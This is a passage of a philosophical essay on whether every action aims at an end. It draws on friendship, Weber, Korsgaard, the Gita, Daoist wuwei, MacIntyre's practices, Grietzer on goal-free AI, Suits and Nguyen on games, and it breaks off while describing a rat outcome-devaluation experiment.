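Hildebrand is less convincing about someone who doesn't feel moved to visit a sick friend but goes because he has vowed to stick by his friends, and who expects his concern to return. His friend may well be grateful for his loyalty and still wish he had wanted to come. Hildebrand says we should judge a friendship by people's feelings and goals over a long period. That helps us decide whether the two are friends, but Stocker could agree that they are and still deny that he made this visit out of friendship.

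Hildebrand adds that acting for the friend's sake is acting for an end. This is true if an end doesn't have to be something to achieve. Immanuel Kant used the word this way when he called persons ends in themselves. He thought that such an end already exists and limits what we may do, and that it is not something for us to produce. Kapur (1991), in *Consequentialism and Friendship*, similarly says that in the best friendships people love the friend as an essential part of their system of ends, and not mainly as a means to amusement or a better career. But a model that measures progress towards a goal can't use the friend herself as the goal, because she already exists and the visitor has no progress to make towards that.

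### Promoting a value and honouring it

Philip Pettit described a related contrast between promoting a value and honouring it. Promoting peace means bringing about as much of it as possible, perhaps by fighting a war that prevents two others, while honouring peace means acting peacefully oneself, even if this leaves less peace in the world.

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon argued that valuing friendship involves more than promoting it. Someone who values friendship has reason to make friends and to encourage friendships among others, but above all she has reason to be loyal to the friends she has and to spend time with them. If she betrayed one friend to make several new ones, we wouldn't say this showed how much she valued friendship.

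Hurka replies on behalf of what Scanlon calls the teleological view, according to which only states of affairs have value and the only response that value calls for is to promote it. He combines three claims:

- Friendship consists largely of appropriate attitudes to other goods, such as a friend's happiness.
- From a person's own point of view, her friend's happiness is worth more than a stranger's.
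- An attitude is always worth less than the good it concerns.

Suppose, for example, that from Ann's point of view a year of her friend Beth's happiness is worth 100 and a year of a stranger's happiness is worth 20. If an attitude is worth a quarter as much as its object, a figure Hurka offers as an example, then one stranger's caring about another stranger's year of happiness is worth 5 to Ann. If she could make strangers care about each other by ruining Beth's year, she would need to produce twenty such attitudes just to make up for Beth's lost happiness.

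With a hundred strangers, ruining Beth's year would yield the higher sum, and Hurka accepts that a friend's priority is not absolute. But he can still forbid the betrayal, because the teleological view of value is compatible with constraints, which are rules against acts such as lying that hold even when breaking them would produce more value. He adds that lying to a friend may be worse than lying to a stranger.

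These additions let Hurka agree with Scanlon about most cases, but they help a goal-directed theory of action much less. If Ann refuses to lie to Beth because it would be wrong, she is honouring a constraint and need not be trying to keep the total number of lies low. Hurka claims only that friendship can't refute the teleological view, not that the view is true. He also treats simple enjoyment of another's company as less central to friendship, since two people can find each other funny without caring about each other. He may be right, but friends who care about each other also spend hours talking, and most of the time neither is trying to do the other any good.

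Consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, can also separate a person's motive for an act from the judgment of the act. Peter Railton argued in 1984 that the world may go best if people help their friends out of concern for them and without thinking about the general good. Kapur objects that someone who accepts this must think she values her friend only as long as doing so produces the best results overall, and that this is incompatible with valuing the friend for herself. Railton's defenders answer that what justifies a motive need not be part of it. Even if they are right, they have conceded Stocker's point about the motive. The visitor acts out of concern for his friend, and the best overall outcome is at most an observer's reason for approving of him.

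### Acting on a value

The sociologist Max Weber had already made room for acts like these in *Economy and Society*, which appeared after his death in 1920. He distinguished four types of social action:

| Type | What moves the agent | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Instrumentally rational | Expected results, weighed against costs and side effects | Going to the dentist |
| Value-rational | Belief that acting in a certain way is valuable in itself, whatever its success | Keeping a promise to the dead |
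| Affectual | A present emotion | Kicking a door |
| Traditional | Ingrained habit | A family's usual greeting |

Weber's own examples of value-rational action include acting from duty, honour, a religious calling and personal loyalty; the examples in the table are not his. He knew that people mix the types. The daughter, for example, plants the tree because she promised, but she may choose the nursery by its prices. She does try to get a living tree into the ground, so "whatever its success" applies only to success in anything beyond keeping her word.

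Weber remarked that value-rational action always looks irrational from an instrumental point of view. He added that it looks more irrational the more absolutely the agent holds the value, because she then pays less attention to consequences. This follows if only consequences can count as reasons. But the daughter has a reason, and she can use it to work out what to plant and where.

Elizabeth Anderson explains how such reasons work in *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993). She argues that people value things in different ways, such as by loving, respecting or admiring them, and that a rational action adequately expresses attitudes it makes sense to have. In her view, we care about states of affairs because we care about people, animals or things. The visitor wants his friend to be comfortable because he loves her, and it would be odd to explain his love by her capacity for comfort.

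Anderson's idea is broader than the view that people act to express an emotion such as joy. It also covers lasting attitudes such as respect, and shared norms help determine which actions express them. In a town where neighbours take food to the bereaved, someone who leaves a pie on the doorstep expresses sympathy even if nobody eats it.

A theory of this kind might seem to excuse people who are too pleased with their own gestures. The visitor, for example, may express his affection by staying for three hours while his friend longs to sleep. Anderson can reply that he expresses it badly, since loving someone includes caring how things go for her. On this account, results still matter because the friend matters.

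### Can values replace ends?

Sylvan goes further and denies that instrumental rationality, meaning rationality in taking means to ends, is a basic part of practical reason. A politician reasons instrumentally when he intends to bring about peace, believes that disarmament would help, and decides to pursue disarmament as a means. But suppose a woman wants to respect her housemate's privacy. She asks herself what this involves and decides to knock and wait. On this occasion, knocking is itself respecting her housemate's privacy, rather than a means of producing a world with more respect for privacy in it.

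Sylvan therefore replaces ends with values for whose sake people act, such as equality, truth or happiness. These values are at the top of a person's practical thinking. The person forms intentions for their sake and works out smaller steps from those intentions. Some steps are parts of what the person is doing, as laying a block is part of building a toy house. Others are preconditions, as buying the blocks is. Sylvan thinks neither kind is a means in the ordinary sense.

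Sylvan argues that treating one's own actions purely as means is alienating. Someone who takes each bite of a sandwich only to finish it misses the enjoyment of eating it. Similarly, a factory worker who works only for the pay may see no value in the work itself. Sylvan holds that being fully rational can't require people to relate to their own actions in this way.

Another argument is that a fundamental explanation should use the more general relation. Physicists explain both a kick and the pull of gravity as forces, and Sylvan thinks we should likewise treat "in order to" as a special case of "for the sake of". But generality alone does not make a relation more fundamental. "Because" is more general than either, and nobody thinks it reveals more about why people act.

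Headache pills are a problem for the proposal. When a woman takes a pill to get rid of a headache, taking it is not part of the headache's going away, and it does more than put her in a position to lose the headache. It is a means, and it need not be alienated. Sylvan grants that "in order to" may name a real instrumental link, but insists that a value lies behind it, here perhaps her comfort. Yet if she knew that the pill didn't work, it would make no sense to take it for the sake of her comfort, so we need her belief about the result to explain why she takes it. Sylvan's account is more convincing about a person's ultimate values than about every step she takes to serve them.

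### This act for the sake of this end

In *Self-Constitution* (2009), the Kantian philosopher Christine Korsgaard holds that an action can have an aim and also be valuable in itself. She distinguishes an *act*, such as making a promise, from an *action*, which includes both the act and its end, such as making a promise in order to reassure a friend. On her view, a person chooses the whole action, "this act for the sake of this end".

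In an example from Fyfe's *Constructing Our Moral World* (2023), Mike, who is comfortably off, goes to a barber on the brink of bankruptcy, sees firefighting memorabilia on the walls, and pretends to be a fireman to get a free haircut. Fyfe uses the story to explain the Kantian objection that Mike treats the barber as an object to manipulate. In Korsgaard's terms, the act is saying that he is a fireman and the end is a free haircut. The wrong lies in the combination of the two, since an actor might blamelessly say the same words on stage and there is nothing wrong with wanting a free haircut.

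The value of a good action can likewise depend on the combination of the act and its end. The visitor sits with his friend in order to cheer her up, and he thinks that doing this for this end is worthwhile. So he has an aim, and he also values the action for itself. The soldier in Ackrill's puzzle can value standing firm to save the city in the same way. Someone who acts from duty can also aim at a result. A person who rescues a child out of duty is trying to save the child, and she thinks she should do so because of her sense of duty.

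Korsgaard's account keeps the claim that every action has an end, but holds that the agent chooses between actions and not only between results. Suppose the visitor could cheer his friend up just as well by forging a loving letter from her estranged son. If he were choosing only between results, he would have no reason to prefer the visit. On Korsgaard's account, he can reject the forgery as not worth doing, even though it has the same end. A defender of goal-directed models could try to give the forgery a low utility, or could say that the visitor has the further goal of acting well. But sitting by the bed for her sake is how he acts well, not a means to having acted well.

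One problem with this solution is that someone who has a tooth drilled in order to keep it can also think that the whole action is worth doing, and so seems to be doing it for its own sake too. Korsgaard can say that the drilling, rather than the whole action, is a means. But to distinguish the patient from the stroller, we must still ask whether the end inside the action is a further result or the activity itself.

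Her account of value may also be hard to reconcile with friendship. In Fyfe's reconstruction, Korsgaard holds that people must regard the ends they choose as good, and that their choice makes those ends good. The visitor would more naturally say that he chose to go because his friend matters. Korsgaard also argues that anyone who sees his own choices as conferring value must see other people's choices that way too, which would give him a reason to respect what his friend chooses. Fyfe, who is sympathetic to her, calls this the most problematic step in the argument.

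### Action without desire for its fruits

In the *Bhagavad Gita*, a Hindu scripture that is part of the epic *Mahabharata*, the warrior Arjuna refuses to fight a battle against his relatives and teachers. Krishna, the god acting as his charioteer, tells him in verse 2.47 that he has a claim only to the action, never to its fruits. Arjuna must not make the fruits his motive or become attached to inaction. In the next verse, Krishna advises him to be the same in success and failure.

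Later writers call this ideal *nishkama karma*, or desireless action. Many interpreters have argued that Krishna can't mean it literally, because he tells Arjuna to act and nobody can act without a desire. They conclude that he must be forbidding only some desires, perhaps selfish ones or those that involve attachment. Their premise that nobody can act without a desire is close to the belief-desire model.

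Christopher Framarin rejects that premise in a 2006 article and in *Desire and Motivation in Indian Philosophy* (2009). He argues that Krishna forbids all desires, and that Krishna can do so consistently because action requires a goal but not a desire. Arjuna can have the goal of fighting as his duty requires without the usual signs of desire, such as delight when he is winning and misery when he is not.

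Some verses support each side. In 2.71 Krishna praises the man who gives up all desires. In 7.11 he identifies himself with the desire in living beings that does not conflict with *dharma*, or right conduct, so he seems to approve of some desires. In 3.25 he says that the wise should act without attachment, wanting to hold the world together. The Sanskrit form ordinarily expresses a wish, which favours the other interpreters, though Framarin can take it to express a goal. Interpreters who think that only selfish desires are forbidden have the difficulty of explaining whether a person's desire for her own liberation is selfish.

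The dispute depends partly on what counts as a desire. In the thin sense that Nagel described, anyone who intentionally pursues something wants it, so action without any desire is impossible. Krishna probably isn't talking about desire in that sense, since a man couldn't give it up without ceasing to act. In a richer sense that includes craving and disappointment, acting literally without desire is at least conceivable, and Framarin's distinction is helpful.

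Even on the literal reading, Arjuna would still be acting toward a goal. He would point his arrows at the enemy, correct his aim when he missed, and stop when the battle was over. An observer could predict his actions from his goal. The *Gita* is therefore a problem for a theory that requires desire in the richer sense, but not for the broader claim that every action has some end.

### Butcher Ding and the useless tree

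The Daoist ideal of *wuwei* may go further, since on some readings it means acting without any purpose. Chapter 48 of the *Daode Jing* describes a person who follows the Way, or *dao*, by doing less each day until he does nothing, and then nothing remains undone. In chapter 57 a sage says that when he does nothing, the people transform themselves.

These passages promise results, so some readers take *wuwei* to be a method. On their reading, a ruler who interferes less will have a more orderly state, much as a gardener may get better seedlings by leaving them alone. The historian Herrlee Creel called this side of Daoism "purposive" and contrasted it with a "contemplative" side, on which the sage has really given up trying to control things. If the contemplative reading is right, the ruler can't adopt *wuwei* to bring about good order, because he would still be aiming at a result.

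A central question in Edward Slingerland's *Effortless Action* (2003) is how anyone can try not to try. He thinks *wuwei* names a state of mind in which a person acts effectively without effort or self-consciousness. Such a person could still have a purpose. Chris Fraser has objected that early Chinese thinkers did not all share this ideal, so a reading that suits one text may not suit another.

The best-known illustration is the story of Butcher Ding in chapter 3 of the *Zhuangzi*, another Daoist classic. Ding cuts up an ox for his lord in movements as rhythmic as a dance. He says that when he began he saw whole oxen, but after three years he no longer did. Now he meets the ox with his spirit and not his eyes, and his blade follows the gaps that are already there. An ordinary butcher needs a new knife every month, but Ding has used his for nineteen years on thousands of oxen, and it is still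 as sharp as if fresh from the whetstone.

On one reading, Ding no longer has any purpose of his own and simply follows the grain of the ox. On another, he is just so skilled that he no longer has to think about his movements. A. C. Graham's interpretation of the *Zhuangzi* lies between the two. He thought that the sage becomes fully aware of his situation and lets his response come spontaneously, rather than choosing by weighing ends against principles.

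Ding has clearly stopped deliberating, but the details of the story suggest that he still has an end. When he comes to a difficult joint, he slows down, watches closely and moves the knife very slightly. When the ox falls apart, he stops, looks around with satisfaction, wipes the knife and puts it away. He is responding to how the work is going, and he knows when he has finished. He tells his lord that he cares about the Way, which goes beyond skill, so cutting up oxen may not be his only end.

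The word *wuwei* doesn't occur in that story, but it does occur at the end of chapter 1, where the logician Huizi complains about a big tree that is too gnarled for any carpenter to use. Zhuangzi suggests that he plant it in an empty wilderness, wander about beside it doing nothing, and sleep in its shade. This is a better example than Ding of acting without trying to get anything done. Even so, like the woman who goes out for a stroll after supper, Huizi would be wandering because it is a pleasant way to spend the time.

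## Do practices and games have goals?

Huizi could wander under his useless tree without anyone's help, and it is hard to see how he could do it badly. Chess, mathematics and singing, by contrast, have standards that people have worked out together over a long time, and a beginner has to learn them from others. Anyone who plays chess also has a clear goal, which is to checkmate the opponent. This seems to count against the view of some philosophers that activities like these show goal-directed models to be wrong about much of what people do.

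### Chess for sweets

The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre called such activities practices in *After Virtue* (1981). A practice is a coherent, complex and socially established activity that people carry on cooperatively. Its standards of excellence partly define it, so someone who ignored them all would be doing something else. By trying to meet these standards, people obtain goods *internal* to the practice and extend their abilities and their ideas of what the practice is for. MacIntyre counted chess and farming as practices, but not noughts and crosses or planting turnips. The daughter's planting of the pear tree would presumably not count either, though gardening might.

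A practice's internal goods are those a person can get only by taking part in it or in a very similar practice. The satisfaction of seeing five moves ahead is internal to chess. Money and fame are external goods, because a chess player could also get them in other ways, such as by singing.

MacIntyre illustrated the difference with a child who learns chess because an adult offers sweets for playing. ProPEL Matters' *MacIntyre on practices and education* (2015) explains that a child who plays only for the sweets has no reason not to cheat. In time the child may discover what is good about chess and, as *Moral education at work* describes it, no longer need the reward. Cheating would then defeat the child's purpose, because winning that way brings none of the pleasure of outthinking someone.

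The claim that the child has "no reason not to cheat" is a little too strong. The child may be afraid of getting caught, or may not want to deceive a kind adult. But these are reasons against cheating at anything, and the child has none specific to chess until they care about the game.

According to Keith Breen's summary, quoted in On Work's *On MacIntyre*, MacIntyre accepts that external goods are genuine goods, that fishing and farming aim at internal and external goods at once, and that every practice needs external goods to survive. A fishing crew, for example, has to land some fish. So a practice can have end-states, and its participants can want them badly.

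Goal-directed models have difficulty with the last part of MacIntyre's definition, that people's ideas of the ends grow as they pursue them. A young farmer may think a good year is one with a large harvest. After twenty years, she may think it also depends on the state of the soil and the hedges. A modeller who had defined the farmer's goal as tonnes of wheat would have to revise it, and could only find out how by farming or asking a farmer.

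### Brewer's attack on "world-making"

Talbot Brewer built on MacIntyre and Anscombe in *The Retrieval of Ethics* (2009). He attacked what he called the world-making conception of agency, on which every action gets its point from the state of affairs the agent hopes to bring about. People who hold this view answer the example of the stroll by saying that the woman wants it to be the case that she is strolling, and brings this about by strolling. Brewer thought this treated strolling as a kind of manufacture, with the stroll as its product.

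He traced the mistake to a theory of desire, which he summed up in three "dogmas". Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews sets them out in its review of the book:

1. A desire is always a desire *that* something be so.
2. To have the desire is to be disposed to act in ways that would make it so.
3. A desire and a belief can together make sense of any action.

Davidson's original model does not clearly include the first dogma, because the attitudes in it are towards *actions* of a certain kind. It does include something like the third dogma, at least for actions done for a reason.

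Brewer proposed that desiring something is more like loving a person than like trying to bring something about. Someone who loves a friend tries to understand and appreciate a person who already exists. Similarly, Brewer thought that wanting to philosophise means feeling the attraction of philosophy's ideals. This usually leads a person to start philosophising, but he held that starting expresses the desire and is not what the desire is for.

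Brewer was thinking above all of what he called *dialectical activities*. A person starts such an activity with only a vague sense of what is good about it. Doing it helps her understand that good better, which helps her do the activity better and so understand still more. Friendship is one, as Ferrero said, and Brewer added conversation, philosophy, and making and enjoying art. He took the pattern from early Christian writers such as Gregory of Nyssa, who described a longing for God in which there is always more to understand. Brewer left open whether everything people do for its own sake is dialectical. A stroll, for example, probably isn't, unless the person walking takes it unusually seriously.

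The reviewer doubts that desires, as Brewer conceives them, can play their usual role in a theory of action. Suppose a woman's love of philosophy makes her want to write a paper. Writing it would fulfil that desire, and a broken computer could thwart it. But if an action can only express a desire, as laughing expresses joy, it is unclear how anything could fulfil or thwart that desire. The reviewer suggests that her love of the ideal gives rise to ordinary desires to do particular things, and that these desires give her ends to pursue.

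This seems right, and it leaves most of Brewer's point intact. The finished paper is an end-state, but the woman wants it to be a *good* paper, and she is still finding out what that means. The reviewer also points out that Brewer exaggerated how many philosophers hold the world-making view. Kantians don't explain action by beliefs and desires alone, and Nagel tried hard to explain how the value of doing something differs from the value of its happening.

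### The blues singer

Brewer uses the example of a blues singer to show how someone can get a clearer idea of an activity's end while doing it. The singer is looking for the best way to sing one part of a song, but she can't say in advance how it should sound. She tries it, listens to herself, and tries again with a different intonation. Each attempt gives her a better idea of what the song could be, and so of what she was trying to do.

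A defender of goal-directed models could describe the singer's attempts as a search, with the best version as the goal and each attempt as a means of finding it. This description fits someone tuning a guitar well. He knows which note he wants, he can tell how far off he is, and he could let an electronic tuner guide him.

As the singer looks for a better version, she is also learning what makes one version better than another, and an intonation that pleased her at ten o'clock may sound tasteless to her by noon. The defender could say that she merely knows less, and compare her to a walker who looks for the highest hill in a fog. He has a goal even though he doesn't know where the hill is. But he knows from the start what makes one hill higher than another.

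The defender can make the goal more abstract and say that she wants whichever version she would prefer after trying enough of them. This is probably true of her throughout, and it specifies when she would be satisfied. But she can't use it to decide what to try next, and has only her present, half-formed sense of the song to guide her.

Brewer also held that the same sounds would not have the same value if they came from a recording, or from someone who merely copied the movements of her lips. Offering the singer a recording is like offering the chess player a board with the king already in checkmate. Her record company might gladly accept the recording, and so might she if she has a deadline. But insofar as she wants to find the right way to sing the line herself, a recording is no use to her. Nor would she want to skip the hours she spends absorbed in looking for it, unlike a dental patient,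 who would want to skip the drilling.

### Ritual, and the evidence about motivation

In *Dialectical Activity, Ritual, and Value*, Christopher Cordner (2014) agrees with Brewer that people do more than bring about states of affairs, but objects that Brewer overlooks ritual. He argues that ritual affirms and deepens our presence to the world and to each other, and that Brewer's account can't properly recognise this. A family might light a candle every year on the anniversary of a death. They aren't trying to get better at it, they may understand it no better in the tenth year than in the first, and changes meant to improve it might spoil it.

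Brewer could reply that he never claimed all activity valued for its own sake is dialectical, so the candle can be an exception. He could add that some people come to understand a ritual better by repeating it. But Cordner thinks many dialectical activities have a ritual side too, and for these the reply is not enough. For example, two old friends may always begin their talks by making tea in the same pot. The tea is part of what is good about the friendship, though it doesn't help them understand friendship any better.

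Brewer pictured a good life as a unified dialectical activity, in which a person's sense of what is good draws her on. In *Drawn to the Good* (2011), Lorraine Besser-Jones argued that this picture is implausible because it conflicts with psychologists' findings about what motivates people.

Her later work suggests what she would put in its place. Curren (2023) notes that it rests on self-determination theory, the psychological theory that people have basic needs for autonomy, competence and connection with others. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, her book *Eudaimonic Ethics* treats virtue as good only as a means to meeting one's own psychological needs.

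Other writers draw nearly the opposite conclusion from the same theory. Curren and Ryan (2020) argue in *Moral self-determination* that people can respond to the value of persons and things, and that an upbringing that supports their basic needs makes them likely to do so. A person's needs could thus explain how she came to care about others without being what she cares about. A child who feels safe and capable at a chess club may come to love chess, but it would be odd to say that she plays in order to feel capable.

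This answers Besser-Jones only in part, because Curren and Ryan describe what a good education can produce, while Brewer seems to need people to be drawn to the good more generally. But Besser-Jones objects mainly to Brewer's view of a whole life. The singer could spend her morning as Brewer describes even if the rest of her life were a muddle.

### Promoting mathematics mathematically

In *After Orthogonality* (The Gradient, 2026), Peli Grietzer goes further than Brewer, arguing that rational people don't have goals and that rational AI systems shouldn't either. On his view, people act rationally when they fit their actions to practices, a term he adapts from MacIntyre.

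Grietzer defines a practice as a network of actions, dispositions to act, resources, and criteria for judging actions, in which actions that score well by the criteria reliably tend to cause further actions that score well. He sums up what people in a practice do as "promote *x* *x*-ingly". For example, artists promote art by making good art, and someone who cares about kindness tries to spread it by kind means.

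Grietzer takes his main example from the mathematician Terence Tao, who, in trying to say what good mathematics is, suggested that the best work is part of a larger story and leads to more good work of many kinds. On Grietzer's reading, an excellent piece of mathematics builds on earlier excellent work and tends to bring about later excellent work that builds on it. It usually also has merits that are easier to recognise, such as an elegant proof or a strong theorem. Which of these merits matter most depends on the state of the field.

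Grietzer argues that in normal circumstances it makes no practical difference whether mathematicians are trying to produce as much good mathematics as possible or just to do excellent work, because doing excellent work is roughly the most effective *mathematical* way to produce more of it. He thinks this match is no accident, because "mathematical excellence" would not refer to anything if there were no quality that led to more of itself in this way.

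The restriction to mathematical means is important because someone who simply wanted the truth about some question to spread might bribe journal editors, or fake an experiment to support a result she was already sure of. Grietzer cites Liam Kofi Bright's argument that scientists devoted to maximising truth could be expected to commit fraud. If scientists promote science only by doing good science, then which ideas last depends partly on other people's scrutiny, not just on one person's confidence.

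Grietzer also offers an explanation of how people argue about the value of what they do. Defenders of research in quantum physics often mention the technology that came out of it, even though they think the research is worth doing in itself. Grietzer thinks the useful results are *evidence* that the research is worthwhile in itself, because they show that it belongs to a larger whole whose parts support each other. A consequentialist may suspect instead that the technology is the real reason for the research. Grietzer's explanation describes such arguments well, but it is less clear that it justifies them. Advances in one method of fraud probably encourage advances in others, but nobody takes that as evidence that fraud is worthwhile in itself. Grietzer does require that the easily recognised merits of a practice already seem valuable, so his argument cannot show that anything is valuable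 without assuming some values first.

Grietzer's definition also fits some acts better than others. The man who sits with his unconscious friend is being an excellent friend, but the friendship will end when she dies, and his visit will not lead to more of it. Grietzer can answer that he requires only a reliable tendency, and that loyalty usually sustains friendships. That is true, but it has little to do with why the man is sitting there.

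### Is anything still maximised?

Grietzer's claim that rational people have no goals sits awkwardly with the rule he gives for someone devoted to a quality such as kindness. She rates each action she could take by adding two numbers:

value of action *a* = *f*(how kind *a* is) + *g*(how much kindness to expect from her later actions if she does *a*)

Both *f* and *g* have upper limits, and *g* has the lower one. She will therefore accept a slightly less kind action if it leads to much more kindness later, but no amount of later kindness can make up for a very unkind action now. She then chooses the action with the highest total.

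This is a utility function, and she is maximising it. Grietzer concedes in a note that such deliberation can be described as maximising expected utility, though with an "unnatural-looking" function. He uses "consequentialist" to mean, roughly, someone who judges outcomes separately from the means, so that whether she herself does an act counts for little in how she ranks whole histories of the world. The person devoted to kindness is not a consequentialist in this sense, because the kindness of what she does now counts for a great deal in her ranking.

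Grietzer denies that rational action always aims at an end-state. His view allows that a mathematician has an end, which is to do excellent mathematics, and his formula implies that we can describe her as if she maximised something. So "rational people don't have goals" is true only if a goal must be something people value regardless of how they get it. Even then it needs qualifying, because a mathematician may at times be trying to prove a particular lemma.

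Grietzer's further defence is that the thing to be maximised makes sense only inside the practice. Suppose we value philosophy and think Aristotle's was the best. Should we fill the universe with separate copies of ancient Greece, so that each can produce its own Aristotle? Grietzer thinks questions like this have only arbitrary answers, and that they don't arise for someone who is trying to contribute to philosophy as it now stands. This is a good reason to doubt that "the total amount of philosophical excellence" names a quantity that anyone could maximise across all possible worlds. But a person can maximise something over the options in front of her without having views about the universe, as a cook does when she makes the best supper she can from what is in the cupboard.

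Grietzer himself mentions a case in which doing excellent mathematics and promoting mathematics require different actions. A billionaire promises to give 100 billion dollars to mathematical research if Jacob Lurie, an eminent mathematician, does some long division by hand. The long division would be poor mathematics, but it would do more for mathematics than any theorem. Most people who love the subject would tell Lurie to do it. If they are right, a mathematician can care about the future of mathematics as a result to bring about, as well as about doing mathematics well.

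Grietzer's discussion of AI depends heavily on what counts as doing mathematics. An AI system that promoted mathematics only mathematically would try to influence the future only by producing good mathematical work. But a human mathematician also takes the bus to her office and may buy amphetamines to stay awake, and it is hard to say which of these activities are part of her mathematics. It is just as hard to say whether an AI system would still be doing mathematics if it searched for papers, or if it used up the whole planet for computing power. Grietzer calls the prospects good but not simple. He suggests that kindness, honesty and similar virtues are themselves practices, which govern how one carries out all the others.

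Haoqi Zhang, who studies how people interact with computers, used Brewer's ideas in 2024 to argue that computers have a basic limit. A computer turns inputs into outputs, so it is well suited to producing results people want. But the value of a dialectical activity lies in engaging in it, and nobody can delegate that. If a program writes a mother's speech for her child's graduation, the speech may be good, but she will not have searched for the words herself. Computers can still help indirectly, for instance by saving people time or by letting friends talk across an ocean. The point about delegation is convincing, but it isn't specific to computers, since the mother would miss the same thing if she hired a human speechwriter.

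### What a golfer has to accept

Games have clear goals, such as getting a golf ball into a hole, while mathematicians can argue for years about what good mathematics is. Suits used these clear goals to define games. His definition has four parts, three of which have names containing the word "lusory", from the Latin for a game.

| Part of the definition | In a footrace | In golf |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-lusory goal: a state of affairs that one can describe without mentioning the game | Being over the line before the others | The ball's being in the hole |
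| Lusory means: the permitted ways of reaching it | Running round the track | Hitting the ball with a club |
| Constitutive rules: rules that forbid more efficient ways | No cutting across the infield and no tripping | No carrying the ball to the hole |
| Lusory attitude: accepting the rules just so that the activity can take place | Keeping to the track so that there can be a race | Using the club so that there can be a round of golf |

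The pre-lusory goal can be almost anything someone could bring about. A dog could achieve golf's pre-lusory goal by dropping the ball in the hole. To *win*, a player must reach the goal by permitted means, so we can't define winning without mentioning the rules.

Some rules, such as "keep your eye on the ball" in golf, are advice on playing well rather than constitutive rules. A golfer who ignores this advice plays badly but is still playing golf, while someone who carries the ball to the hole in his pocket is not. Constitutive rules can also forbid too much. Suits imagines a race in which the runners must stay on the track but the finishing line is somewhere else, so no one can finish without breaking the rules.

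Accepting rules like these can look foolish. In ordinary life, people avoid an efficient means because of its other effects, but crossing the infield would do the runner no harm. She keeps off it only because there is a rule. Suits calls this the bureaucratic justification. He says that it is no justification at all outside games, but that it is a perfectly good one in a race, since without any such rules there would be no race.

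Whether the same movements are a game therefore depends on the person's attitude. A man who runs for a bus because he is late is not playing. But if he enjoys the chase and makes it a rule to leave the house late, he has invented a game, as children do when they decide to reach the gate without stepping on a crack. Suits thinks that people play partly to exercise abilities that have little use in the rest of life, such as a good golf swing.

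Nguyen (2019), in *Games and the Art of Agency*, denies that Suits's account covers everything we call a game. In some role-playing games, the players make up a story together, and there seem to be no obstacles to overcome. He keeps the account as a description of one important kind of play.

### Trying to win for the sake of trying

Nguyen distinguishes two reasons for trying to win. In *achievement play*, the player wants to win, for its own sake or for something that follows from it, such as money. In *striving play*, she adopts the goal of winning for the sake of the struggle. She may value the struggle for its own sake or only because it keeps her fit. Many players have both reasons.

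Nguyen once took up racquetball with his wife, for their health and enjoyment. He imagines that they are evenly matched and that a professional offers free lessons to him alone. If he wanted above all to win, he should accept. But he might sensibly refuse because the lessons would ruin their close games, even though he tries as hard as he can to beat her when they play.

This isn't decisive, because he might want to win and think that only a narrow win is worth having. Nguyen's better evidence comes from what he calls stupid games, which are fun only if people try to win and funniest when they fail. In one, everybody puts a paper bag over their head and stumbles about trying to pull off the others' bags. Players who lose their bags drop out and watch. The last person with a bag on has won, and the best part is waiting for that person to notice. Someone who cared only about winning would misunderstand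 the purpose of the game, and so would someone who stood still and waited for the laughs.

He calls the aims that players adopt in this way *disposable ends*. Before a board game begins, nobody at the table cares about the green tokens. During the game, the same people may care about them a great deal, and when it is over they put the tokens away and forget about them.

While the game lasts, the players also have to forget why they are playing. Nguyen describes a ten-year-old who was beating his father at Monopoly and enjoying it enormously. Whenever his father was about to go bankrupt, the boy gave him money so that he could bankrupt him again. If players try to win for the sake of the struggle, the boy's policy looks efficient, since it gave him more of what he enjoyed. But he had stopped trying to win in the ordinary way, and if everybody played like that, there would be little struggle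 left to enjoy.

Elisabeth Camp doubts that this makes games special. She points out that people often take up knitting or kickboxing for their health or for company, and that this works only if they become interested in the activity. Nguyen replies in *Games Unlike Life* that games are distinctive in how they control which reasons carry over between the game and the rest of life. This is plausible for chess, where a player's affection for her opponent is normally no reason to spare his queen. A knitter, by contrast, may well choose blue wool because her sister likes blue.

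Nguyen also disagrees with Hurka about why the struggle is worth having. Hurka (2022) holds that since getting a ball into a hole is trivial, the value must come from the process, and that games are worth playing because meeting a difficult challenge can be a valuable achievement. Nguyen emphasises aesthetic experience instead, such as a climber's sense that her movement is an elegant solution to the climb, or a chess player's sense that her abilities are just equal to the position. Nguyen's view more easily explains why people enjoy fairly easy games. Hurka's explains why few adults enjoy noughts and crosses for long, though Nguyen could reply that the game also has little elegance.

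### Wanting the end for the sake of the means

Someone who wants to hear a concert starts with that end and chooses the best means of getting there, so she would be pleased if the means turned out to be unnecessary. Someone who sits down to an evening's chess with no money or title at stake usually starts with wanting to play. She adopts the end of checkmating her opponent because without it there would be no game to play.

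The goal of checkmate therefore explains the chess player's moves but not why she spends her evening playing. If we assume she wants checkmate, we can predict much of what she will do at the board, and a chess program could help us. But the assumption does not explain why she is pleased when her opponent finds a good defence, or why she may start without her queen against a beginner. Someone who only wanted checkmate would keep the queen and look for weaker opponents.

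We could try to fix this by saying that her real goal is an enjoyable game and that checkmate is a means to it. This explains the missing queen. But if she chose every move by that goal, she might behave like the boy at Monopoly and put off checkmate whenever the position was interesting. A model of her must either have her pursue checkmate as if nothing else mattered until the game is over and then stop caring about it, or give her the goal of a game in which both players really try to win. In the second case, her goal already includes the way she plays.

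Chess also has an end somewhat like the singer's. A beginner learns from the rules on her first day exactly what checkmate is, but she has to play a good deal of chess, perhaps for years, before she sees why one way of reaching it is beautiful and another merely works.

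## What do experiments show about doing things for their own sake?

A rat can't explain why it presses a lever, so Anthony Dickinson and his colleagues defined goal-directed behaviour by how an animal responds to two changes that an experimenter can make. *Hierarchical Action Control*, a 2019 review, gives their definition, under which an action is goal-directed if it is demonstrably sensitive both to the causal link between the action and its consequences and to the value of those consequences.

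To test for the link between pressing and food, an experimenter can start delivering food whether or not the rat presses. A rat that was pressing to get food should then press less. This resembles the test of offering someone the result of an action without having to do it. To test for the food's value, the experimenter makes the food worthless to the rat, which psychologists call outcome devaluation.

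### Spoiling a rat's reward

*Investigating habits* describes an early experiment of this kind by Christopher Adams. It had three stages:

1. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for sucrose pellets. Some earned 100 pellets and others earned 500.
2. With no lever available, some of the rats in each group ate pellets and then received an injection of lithium chloride, which made them sick. After a few pairings they avoided the pellets. The other rats had pellets and injections at separate times, so they went on liking pellets.
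3. Adams gave all the rats the lever again, but pressing it no longer produced anything.

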